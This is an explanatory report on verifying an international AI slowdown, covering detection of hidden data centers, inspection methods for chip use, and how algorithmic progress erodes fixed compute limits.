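Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029, estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. Most chips sit in data centers too large to hide, and investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

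The remaining 1.5% is not negligible. It would be about 17,000 of the 1.1 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, or 300,000 of the world's total.

Smuggling makes 98.5% look hard to reach if a deal came soon. If China has 1.6 million chips in total, 1.5% is only about 24,000. Even if China declared every legally acquired chip, it would also have to declare about 95% of the smuggled ones, or American investigators would have to find them. The estimate is more plausible for 2029 unless smuggling keeps pace, because chips from 2024 and 2025 will be a much smaller part of China's total by then. Better tracking before then would help more than almost anything inspectors could do afterwards.

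If the coalition controls new chips properly, the set of old chips it has to find is fixed. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that detection is then necessary only when states join, because no further chips can reach hidden sites.

### Searching for hidden sites

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how this evidence changes with the size of the site.

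A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts. It fits into a building of roughly 2,000 square meters but needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on a building that small. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 is about the size of a shipping container and needs only ordinary commercial air conditioning. Photographs from aircraft show much finer detail than satellite images, but they show only the outside of a building, and a country can refuse to let the aircraft in.

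Joshua Clymer ran the best test of satellite detection, using a program he built to pick out data centers in satellite images. It recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which were 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. Four misses are too few to establish 10 megawatts as the threshold for detection, but the results fit the analysis of cooling equipment, which is some reason to take that threshold seriously.

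Electricity records have a similar weakness. Data centers use a lot of power steadily, day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use less at night. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, though this range probably leaves out many in China. Cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also use power steadily, but officials from two governments could plausibly check every such site. At 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s, there are between 10,000 and 30,000 data centers, and the United States alone has millions of other businesses that use a similar amount of electricity, which is too many for inspectors to visit. The records also belong to electricity companies, and those in a country that was cheating would probably not be much help.

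Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. They can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. The million or so chips that nobody can account for put a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. That is a weak limit, since a million H100s would be an enormous cluster, but a single covert project is unlikely to have acquired every untraced chip in the world.

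### Suppliers, spies and whistleblowers

People may be a better source of information than satellites, particularly about a hidden data center. Workers have to build, supply and maintain it, and write the code that runs there. Baker and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that data centers need many specialized components besides AI chips, so suppliers' records could reveal a site missing from the chip registry. News reports and social media posts sometimes mention unusual construction. Inspectors could then visit suspicious buildings, and check that declared data centers contain no hidden rooms. Baker and colleagues concede that these methods would struggle to detect a well-hidden site whose operators kept it secret.

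Whistleblowers are valuable because they know what a building is used for, which overhead photographs can't establish. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten studied would protect them. But smaller sites employ fewer potential whistleblowers, just as they give off less heat. Protection matters most when a government runs the covert project, but it is also less effective then, because the government can threaten the people who work on it.

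That is a reason for states to keep searching on their own. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop "unilateral means of AI compute monitoring", which don't depend on the other side's cooperation. Satellites already work this way. Instruments that pick up vibrations or electromagnetic emissions must be near a suspected site, so they are more useful for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country.

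Combining methods helps a good deal when they fail for different reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that satellites, supplier records and human sources each had a 50% chance of revealing a particular site. If the three were independent, they would all miss it only one time in eight. They probably wouldn't be independent against a determined government, since a state that carefully hides one kind of evidence is likely to hide the others carefully too.

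### What a hidden site could train

How much any of this matters depends on what someone could do with the chips that inspectors miss. At 40% utilization, one H100 performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so the totals for different sites follow directly:

| Hidden site | Power | Detection, if nobody hides it | FLOP in a year | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Mostly possible | 1.3 × 10^26 | 3 days |
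| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Much harder | 1.3 × 10^25 | 4 weeks |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Close to impossible from outside | 1.3 × 10^24 | 9 months |

Even the smallest of these sites could exceed MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP within a year. 10,000 H100s would take nearly eight years to reach a limit of 10^27 FLOP, and 100,000 would take about nine months. Satellites could therefore do much of the policing of a 10^27 limit, at least for undisguised sites. But that limit is too high to stop much today, so the coalition has to choose between a limit it can police from space and one low enough to amount to a pause.

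In *Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary of their conclusion for a general audience, Koopmanschap and Barten write that a pause seems enforceable as long as a training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. This threshold doesn't account for how long a run can last. A run that takes 10,000 H100s a year would take 3,300 of them about three years, and a site of 3,300 is well below the size that satellites can reliably find. A slower run has drawbacks, since chips fail and a model that took three years to train will rely on old methods. But in a pause of several years, a covert project has less reason to hurry than an AI company does today, so the coalition should probably plan for smaller sites than the 10,000 figure suggests.

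Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure is uncertain. It rests on one piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites, but the range for deliberately hidden sites is little more than a guess. They also considered only specialized AI chips, and only whether detection is technically possible. A real agreement might run into problems before reaching those technical limits, for instance because a government refuses inspectors access to a military base.

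### Does MIRI's limit survive this?

MIRI has never promised that inspectors will find every small cluster, and it acknowledged this about its own limit of 16 chips. The best defense of the draft is that its compute limit is low enough that a small violation needn't be a disaster. A hidden site with 100 H100s could exceed that limit in nine months, but after a year it would have performed less than half the FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model that MIRI didn't consider dangerous in the relevant sense. This margin shrinks every year as algorithms improve.

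The draft also gives inspectors ways to find a covert project that don't depend on spotting its buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten classify it as including satellite and aerial surveillance, monitoring of power consumption, protection for whistleblowers, interviews and human intelligence, and checks on where AI researchers work. Only Scher and Thiergart also propose checks on researchers. These could be effective because fairly few people know how to train a leading model, and an inspector might notice if several of them stopped publishing and moved to the same small town.

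This defense is convincing for a site with 100 chips but not for one with 10,000, which could perform 10^26 FLOP in under a year. That is more than Anthropic used for most of the Claude models it released in 2026. Scher and colleagues think a data center of 10,000 chips is probably easy to find. Koopmanschap and Barten agree only if nobody is hiding it. They disagree about how well a government can hide 10 megawatts of computing from another government that is looking for it, a question that public research has hardly begun to answer. The four data centers that Clymer's program missed were simply small, and one appears to have belonged to a university.

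## Checking what declared chips are used for

Once inspectors know where a chip is, they still have to find out what it's being used for. This is hard because training a model and running a finished one use the same basic arithmetic.

Some checks could start almost at once, since they need little more than locks, cameras and people. Others would protect secrets better, but engineers haven't finished building them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart estimated in late 2024 that most methods needed years of research before they would be ready. They were still fairly optimistic about an early agreement, because letting inspectors into the building often makes up for missing technology.

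### Switching chips off

The simplest way to show that a data center isn't training anything is to cut its power, including the backup supply. Inspectors can confirm that the power is off without seeing code or models. They can read the electricity meters, check for on-site generators, and perhaps look for waste heat with thermal cameras. Scher and Thiergart think a coalition could have this working in less than a year.

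A shutdown also stops everything else in the building. Customers lose their AI services, and anyone who runs ordinary computing at the site loses that too. The chips also lose value while idle. Assuming a $40,000 H100 stays useful for five years, leaving it idle wastes $8,000 a year, or $8 billion a year for a million chips. Scher and Thiergart therefore see a shutdown as a measure for emergencies or the first months of an agreement.

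### Running models without training them

To keep existing models available, inspectors need to allow inference while preventing training. The most promising quick method is to limit the links between chips.

Large-scale training spreads the data over thousands of chips. After each step, the chips pool their gradients, which are proposed adjustments to the model's parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the gradients total 200 gigabytes per step, at two bytes each. Inference, or running the trained model, needs no such exchange because each conversation is separate. A few dozen to a few hundred well-connected chips can run a model, and only text has to enter or leave the group.

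Inspectors could therefore divide a data center into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones outside. If the outside link carried 10 megabytes per second, which is plenty for text, exchanging 200 gigabytes would take more than five hours. A training run of 10,000 steps, with one such exchange per step, would take over six years. Suitable network equipment mostly exists already, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code. Cameras and occasional visits would confirm that nobody had added a cable or swapped a chip.

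Scher and Thiergart rate this method as highly feasible within a year, but they worry about progress in distributed training, which lets distant groups of chips train one model while exchanging much less data. A limit strict enough to prevent that might also block permitted services that use images or video. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes adding a router that sends each customer's request to a random pod, which makes it harder to split a model across several pods and train it in pieces. The company aims to make training a model larger than today's frontier models extremely inefficient.

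Link limits don't restrict training inside a single pod. At 40% utilization, 128 H100s could reach MIRI's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in a little over three weeks and 10^24 FLOP in under eight months, but 10^26 would take more than 60 years. Link limits therefore suit an agreement with a high compute limit. Under MIRI's limits, the pods would have to be much smaller, perhaps too small to run the largest models, or inspectors would need some other check.

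Power readings could be that other check. During inference, a chip computes intensively while processing a question, but spends much of its time waiting for data from memory while generating the answer. Its power use can therefore vary in a recognizable way. Cankaya reports in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that Hausenloy and Li built an automated inspector based on Anthropic's Claude. The inspector used telemetry (readings such as power use, memory use and temperature) to judge whether chips were training or serving a model, and how large the model was.

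Checking is much harder when a government wants to deceive the inspectors. Scher and Thiergart think it could probably disguise training as inference by making the training perhaps 20% slower, which a state could easily tolerate. Inspectors could make the readings more reliable by first watching the data center run approved work, with temporary access to the code, and recording the normal readings. They would then need to see the code again only when the readings changed.

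### Resident inspectors

Inspectors can check things that meters can't measure. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes that the United States and China station inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. Choussat and Khoja both work at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. The inspectors could read internal messages, code and records of what the chips were running, but couldn't change anything. They could also question employees and walk around the data centers.

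AI companies already log most of this for their own purposes, and many record their employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most compute and have AI agents search the rest for signs of a violation. Inspectors could then detect forbidden training inside a pod and enforce quite detailed rules, such as a limit on how long AI agents may work by themselves or a list of subjects that post-training may cover.

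Choussat and Khoja think these inspections would make unapproved training runs extremely difficult to hide. That is convincing if a company is trying to deceive its own government, but less so if the government is helping, because the company and government together control the logs that the inspectors read. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors may also struggle to confirm that the code they see is the code the chips are running.

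### Re-running a sample of the work

In 2023, Shavit proposed a way to check a developer's account of its training runs. The developer keeps a record of each run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model saved along the way. Inspectors pick a short stretch between two saved copies and repeat the training from the earlier one. If they arrive at the later copy, the record for that stretch is probably genuine. They need only a small fraction of the compute the developer used.

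The developer gives inspectors a hash of each part of the record before they pick which part to check, so that it can't rewrite that part undetected afterwards. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing anything in the file changes the hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file, so inspectors can hold hashes of a company's most valuable secrets for years without learning the secrets.

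Re-running declared work shows that the chips did it, but a pause requires evidence that they weren't also used for forbidden training. Inspectors get that evidence by adding up the chip time that the verified work used. If the total accounts for nearly all the time the chips were available, too little is left for a forbidden training run.

### One check from start to finish

Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, has worked out in detail how two hostile governments could carry out such a check. Suppose a host state declares that a pod spent the afternoon answering customers' questions with an approved model.

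1. A network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable, reads everything that enters or leaves the pod. It turns each batch of traffic into a hash and sends only the hashes to the inspectors.
2. The host keeps the traffic itself, along with a list of which hashes belong to which piece of work. It also recalculates the hashes, to make sure that the tap isn't sending out anything else.
3. At some later date, the inspectors choose a few hashes at random and ask the host to account for them.
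4. The host brings the original traffic and the model into a sealed room in its own data center. The room contains at least three small computer clusters with no outside connections except a few monitored one-way links. The host trusts one, the inspectors trust another, and a third country trusts the last.
5. Each cluster calculates the hash of the traffic again. If the traffic is missing or the hash is different, the host has failed the check.
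6. Each cluster runs the approved model on the customer's question and compares the answer with the one in the traffic.
7. The clusters compare their results. If they agree, the room sends out a very short message, which either confirms the sample or identifies the suspicious hashes. If they disagree, nothing leaves the room except the news that something is wrong.

If the answers match, the host used those chips as it declared. A mismatch in the sixth step is harder to interpret, because the host may have lied about the work, recorded a setting wrongly or had a faulty machine. Rounding can also cause a mismatch. Computers round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Cankaya thinks the clusters can reproduce an answer exactly if the host records its hardware, software and settings, including how many requests the chips processed together.

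Engineers would still have to measure how often honest data centers fail these checks before governments treat a failure as evidence of cheating. A cheat can blame the equipment if failures are common, but the agreement won't last long if inspectors treat every fault as a violation.

Checking a declared training run in this way is more difficult, because the chips exchange far more data than a tap on the outside link would ever see. Inspectors would have to draw the boundary around the whole training cluster or tap a random sample of the traffic inside it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a study led by researchers at RAND, an American research organization, warns that tapping everything would mean redesigning some of the hardware that connects the chips. (Baker and colleagues think that taps further out could still support re-running.)

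Cankaya's system is still a design on paper, and Cankaya invites engineers to find mistakes in the draft. The monitoring equipment is meant to cost less than 10% as much as the chips it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, but these figures are targets, not estimates. A zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically that a computation took place without revealing the data, might one day replace the sealed room, but it is still very slow. One system needed 803 seconds on an A100 to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed about 2,000 fragments of text, while the processing itself takes less than a second.

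### How many samples are enough?

If a share *p* of the declared work is false, and inspectors check *n* random samples, their chance of catching at least one false declaration is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If every check of falsely declared work detects the lie, inspectors who check 300 samples have a 95% chance of noticing that 1% of the work is falsely declared. With 3,000 samples, they have the same chance of noticing 0.1%. Cankaya emphasizes that the number of samples needed doesn't depend on how many chips there are.

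But 1% of a big country's compute is a lot. Chinese companies owned about 1.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 1% of those could perform 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. So 300 samples might be enough for an agreement with a limit of 10^27 FLOP, but inspectors would need about 43,000 a year for a 95% chance of noticing a run of 10^24 FLOP. Cankaya expects an automated system to screen millions of pieces of work every day, so the number of samples probably wouldn't be the main constraint.

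Computation missing from the records is a more serious problem. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that should take 10^25 FLOP may take 1.5 × 10^25. Inspectors who see only the larger total can't easily tell whether the extra 0.5 × 10^25 FLOP went to repeated calculations or to something else. Power meters would give them an independent but rough estimate of how much computation the chips had done. Limits on the links between pods work better here, because a pod that can't communicate with others can't join a large training run, whatever its records leave out.

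A developer might also split a forbidden run into pieces that each look too small to matter. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, develop a way to detect this from information that cloud companies could realistically collect. For treaties, where the cheater may own the cloud company, Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor even sites with a few hundred chips.

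### Security features inside the chips

In principle, the best evidence of what a chip did could come from the chip itself. It could sign a certificate for each piece of work, recording which code and data it used, so inspectors wouldn't have to infer anything from cables or power meters. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced some of the necessary features. The UK AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot with Anthropic to test a model confidentially.

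Baker and colleagues doubt that chips' current security features would withstand a determined government. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken those of leading companies. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security module that had a high official rating. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacturing, so the owner has to replace the chip. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

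Beijing would also have to trust that American chips contained no hidden functions, and Washington would have to trust the same about Huawei's. Nobody can check the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. The draft recommends giving up on AI chips that both sides trust and instead letting each government check the results on its own machines.

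A compromise is to put the security around the chip. Engineers would enclose an existing server in a box, along with a second, simpler processor to monitor it. The box would destroy the chips if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be ready to install in under two years. If it worked, inspectors could check what the chips were used for without knowing where they were, which might matter to an army that wants to keep its data centers' locations secret.

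### How long the tools would take

The estimates below are from Scher and Thiergart's survey.

| Method | Time until ready | What inspectors need | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switching chips off | Under 1 year | Access to the site and its power supply | Ends permitted uses too |
| Cameras | Under 1 year | Access to the site | Don't show what a chip is computing |
| Link limits | Under 1 year | Access to the site and its network | Distributed training; training inside a pod |
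| Power readings with a baseline | Under 2 years | Temporary access to code | Normal use may change over time |
| Re-running declared work | 1–5 years | Full records, inside a trusted data center | Needs a data center that both sides trust |
| Secure enclosures and chips | 2–5 years | New hardware on every server | Skilled attackers may break them |

These estimates are two years old, but the slower methods don't seem to be two years closer to being ready. Cankaya's draft from this year still lists many components that nobody has built or tested.

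*Verification for International AI Governance*, a large Oxford study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion. They judge that states could not verify rules about data center computations today, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Monitoring devices outside the chips might take only months to design and install. The rest of the time would go to large-scale testing and to a neutral data center that both sides would build and inspect. The study deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, including that distributed training will work well and that states will want to verify even secret military uses of AI. A simple ban on large training runs might therefore need less preparation.

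Because the tools are unreliable, Baker and colleagues propose using six layers of verification at once: features inside chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and ordinary espionage. Each could in principle detect a violation on its own, so a state would have to evade all six to cheat. At present a state could probably get around the first three, which are technical. Even when they are mature, taps and sensors will leave a margin of error, so Baker and colleagues expect them to be most useful early in an agreement, before small amounts of compute become dangerous. They considered only projects that use thousands of chips for months, far above MIRI's limit of 16.

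The three layers that depend on people could start soonest. Hundreds of employees have worked on a single leading model. OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini. Any of them might reveal a violation, but Harack and colleagues wouldn't rely on human sources alone to verify an agreement. These layers will also weaken as AI takes over more of the research, because there will be fewer people to ask.

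### Audited compute disclosures

Companies could start with a simpler version of this domestically. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every rule for slowing AI, short of switching off the chips, depends on knowing how companies use their compute. For example, if a company had to wait before using a new model internally, auditors would have to confirm that none of its chips were running the model during that period, including chips the auditors didn't know about.

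Under the disclosure scheme Larsen and Dean describe, a company logs every job on its chips, recording the person responsible, the type of chip, the hours and the code or model involved. AI and human reviewers then decide which jobs count as capabilities research. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with short descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it says are not capabilities research. An outside auditor checks the figures. Larsen and Dean want false reports to carry real legal liability, partly because chief executives would then check their own companies more carefully.

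Larsen and Dean concede that this basic version isn't robust enough for a slowdown, which would give companies a strong incentive to cheat. A company might label capabilities research as something else or move it to chips outside the audit. They estimate that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% despite this incentive.

An error of 6% is tolerable for some rules but not for others. If the error is 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reports using 15% for capabilities research might really be using 21%. That would weaken a cap on such research but wouldn't make it pointless. The same error could undermine a ban on large training runs, because a company with a million H100-equivalents could hide 60,000 of them, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in about seven weeks.

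These audits also depend on a government that wants to know the truth. Lifland and colleagues recommend moving from domestic rules to international ones as early as feasible, and a treaty could use the same logs and categories. But Beijing is unlikely to trust an American auditor, so Chinese inspectors would need some of the independent checks described above.

### Does a slowdown have to wait for better tools?

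Inspectors usually learn more than they need to. Someone who reads a company's training code to confirm that a run is small also learns how the training works, and can take that knowledge home. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency–security trade-off. It has hindered arms control before. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what the inspectors learned about his security forces to attack him. The treaty banning biological weapons has no formal verification system, partly because inspectors would have seen biotechnology companies' trade secrets.

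According to Choussat and Khoja, sceptics of an early slowdown expect states to refuse any inspection that exposes their secrets. The tools that would protect those secrets can't yet withstand a hostile government, so they conclude that an agreement has to wait, possibly for years. Their view has some historical support, since governments spent decades working out how to verify a ban on chemical weapons before they agreed to one.

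Choussat and Khoja reply that AI companies can't keep their secrets from a determined state. Employees change jobs and publish papers, spies can bribe or threaten them, and hackers can get in through the software or the hardware. Inspectors would then add little to what the other side already knows. Harack and colleagues agree in principle that an inspection does no further harm if a rival's spies have already learned everything it would reveal. But secrets that are easy to steal may not have been stolen yet, and few governments would want to hand over their companies' best methods on the assumption that they had been.

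Choussat and Khoja also point out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades without any advanced technology. The comparison works best for the crudest checks, such as counting chips or cables by hand, because an inspector can't see what a chip is computing.

How much inspectors need to know depends on how complicated the rule is. They can confirm that a data center has no power, or that its pods can barely communicate, without reading any code. A coalition that wanted to halt large training runs could therefore probably begin with crude methods and keep most of its secrets. For subtler rules, such as a cap on capabilities research or a ban on small amounts of post-training, it would need intrusive inspectors or unfinished tools. After its initial halt, Plan A would reduce this problem by making companies publish almost all their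 research.

States could also combine the two approaches by switching off any chips whose use inspectors can't yet verify, then turning them back on as verification tools improve. This would be expensive, and the United States would pay far more than China, which has far fewer chips. The United States therefore has a stronger financial reason to develop the tools before it needs them.

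## How fast better algorithms erode a fixed limit

Even if inspectors found every chip and checked everything it did, a limit fixed at a certain number of FLOP would eventually stop working as algorithms improved. Call the compute that a dangerous model needs today *C*, the limit *L*, and the factor by which the requirement falls each year *r*. As in the earlier example of a tenfold margin, the number of years until the requirement reaches the limit is

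*t* = ln(*C*/*L*) / ln *r*.

MIRI has proposed a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP. A dangerous model that would need 10^27 FLOP today would come within that limit in 6.3 years if better algorithms cut the compute needed threefold a year, and in 3.9 years if they cut it sixfold. If research slowed so that a sixfold cut took four years instead of one, the compute needed would fall only 1.57-fold a year, and the model would stay above the limit for 15 years.

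The 10^27 is only an example, because nobody knows the true figure. AI companies use scaling laws to predict a large model's performance from experiments with small ones. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, these laws can't provide the true figure because they predict a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next fragment of text, and nobody can reliably translate a given loss into an ability to do research. The laws also assume that algorithms and data stay the same.

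A moderate error in *C* does limited damage. If the true value is ten times lower, the limit lasts 2.1 years less at threefold progress and 1.3 years less at sixfold. If *C* is already close to *L* or below it, however, the limit gives little or no protection from the first day.

### Measuring the yearly gain

Researchers measure *r* by estimating how much less compute newer methods need to reach the same performance. The threefold figure that treaty proposals usually cite comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and other researchers, at Epoch AI. They compared hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a review of the evidence by the research group Forethought, gives a wide range for the halving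 time, from 5 to 14 months, or a 1.8- to 5.3-fold reduction each year. It adds that the estimate covers models before post-training, so it leaves out a good deal of recent progress.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test results instead of loss. Most tests for AI become too easy within a year or two, so they combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

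capability = *k* × ln(training FLOP) + *b*,

where *k* is how much extra compute helps and *b* rises as algorithms and data improve. To find *k*, they needed groups of models that differed in compute but not in methods. They had enough data for only three, all from Meta's Llama series and with four models each, which gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

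*r* = e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

The estimate of sixfold progress a year depends heavily on twelve models from one company. The Llama 2 models alone would give fourfold, and the Llama 3.1 models twentyfold. Extra compute seemed to help the 3.1 models less, which raises their estimate because the method attributes to algorithms any progress that compute doesn't explain. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. Their full range runs from no progress to fiftyfold a year.

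They also found progress of about ninefold a year among the models that got the most capability out of their compute, which aren't always the most capable ones. This may be the better figure for a treaty, since a covert project with few chips would want the methods behind these models. Using it would reduce the 3.9 years to 3.1.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists two other estimates, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, for pre-training and post-training together. It also mentions that algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 made it 700 times faster to train a model as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. That is about 2.5-fold a year, though GPT-2 was a small model.

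| Estimate | Fall in required compute per year | Time for 10^27 to fall to 10^24 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching GPT-2's loss, 2019–2026 | 2.5-fold | 7.4 years |
| Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 6.6 years |
| Pre- and post-training, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 5.5 years |
| Test scores, most capable models | 6-fold | 3.9 years |
| Test scores, most efficient models | 9-fold | 3.1 years |
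| Pre- and post-training, higher estimate | 10-fold | 3.0 years |

The newer estimates tend to be higher, which fits Anthropic's own account. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has contributed more than anything else to the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. This month Anthropic followed OpenAI in publishing how the loss of its models has fallen over time. If both companies also published the compute used to train each model, outsiders could estimate *r* much better than they can from Llama. Loss would still not measure the gains from reinforcement learning, which happens after pre-training.

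Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP also bears on *C*. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called it really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute, and noted that the figure includes reinforcement learning. The worry is greatest for Plan A, which would make companies publish their algorithms on the assumption that every cluster large enough to use them is monitored. Vladimir Nesov replied that the strongest Claude models may well have used more. If one of them took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods have since become three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP. These figures are Nesov's guesses, but "most models" might not include the ones that a treaty is meant to prevent.

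### Falling prices are a different measure

Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. That figure measures the price of using a finished model, not the compute needed to train one, so putting 13 into the formula would wrongly suggest that the limit lasts only 2.7 years.

Prices fall because chips get cheaper and companies accept lower profit margins, not just because algorithms improve. Forethought makes this point about an earlier estimate that the cost of running a model of given quality halved every 3.6 months, or fell tenfold a year. It thinks software probably accounts for most of the fall. But developers can also lower the price of running a model by raising the amount of compute used to train it, for example by training a small model for longer than usual.

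### Gains that depend on scale

The formula assumes that a better algorithm helps a small training run as much as a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with and without various improvements from the past decade. Most of the improvements raised training efficiency less than twofold. Together, all those tested gave a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM, the leading design before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold, so some improvements evidently overlap. Even with generous allowances for untested improvements, the total was less than a hundredfold, whereas the Epoch AI study had found 22,000-fold.

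Most of the missing progress seems to come from two changes that help more as training runs get larger. One was replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The Transformer's advantage was about 8-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a better one. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, it would be about 350-fold. The other change was dividing compute better between larger models and more data. Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year, and these two changes account for 88% of it, measured logarithmically.

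A compute limit could last longer if better algorithms help large training runs more than small ones. Davidson, who works at Forethought, gives an example with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). Suppose a new design makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient, but a run of 10^20 only 1.1 times. An estimate of *r* from frontier models would then overstate how quickly the limit erodes for anyone confined to small runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures from Gundlach's group that put efficiency gains at 2.5-fold a year at the frontier and 1.5-fold for small runs. At 1.5-fold a year, a thousandfold margin would last 17 years.

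But Gundlach and colleagues' example of a "small" scale is 10^16 FLOP, and their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is a hundred million times higher than that example, and about 77 times higher than the 2023 budget at which they already estimate enormous gains. So a developer who stayed just below the limit would get most of the benefit of existing methods. The limit would protect against future methods if those bring gains only in still larger runs. The protection would also grow if the coalition later lowered the limit.

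Davidson doubts that the effect is large even for future methods. If a company compares each year's algorithms with last year's, only one year's growth in compute inflates the comparison. In another invented example, correcting for this reduces a gain of about threefold to 2.5-fold. But Davidson is considering what happens when compute stays constant. A treaty that cut the largest permitted run from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP would be a much bigger change and might require a bigger correction.

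Gundlach and colleagues also show that the measured rate of progress depends heavily on the design used for comparison. When a Transformer that uses only some of its parameters for each fragment of text is trained with more compute every year, its efficiency appears to grow 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at about twice that of an ordinary Transformer. Rapid past progress relative to an old design therefore doesn't guarantee any progress beyond today's models.

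### How much compute research needs

A pause would also affect *r*, since researchers need compute to test ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used in the original experiments behind 36 pre-training innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, or with no more total compute than it took to train GPT-2. Nine needed almost no FLOP, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. Barnett, who works at MIRI, concludes that limits on compute alone probably won't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

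The Transformer is the most striking case. Its inventors used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a machine with eight older chips, whose combined speed was less than a tenth of an H100's. One H100 could repeat all their published experiments in a little over a day. The change that Gundlach and colleagues credit with most of the decade's progress therefore took very little compute to discover, although getting its full benefit took large training runs. A similar discovery could presumably be made on eight H100s during a pause, and a coalition couldn't hope to find everyone who has that many.

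Recognizing such a discovery may be harder. Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and much of the later work to confirm that a method still helps in large models. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites AI developers who say that many ideas look good in small experiments and then disappoint in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues point out the opposite problem, that a method that helps greatly at scale may look mediocre in a small test, so nobody pursues it. AI companies behave as if large experiments are worth paying for. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

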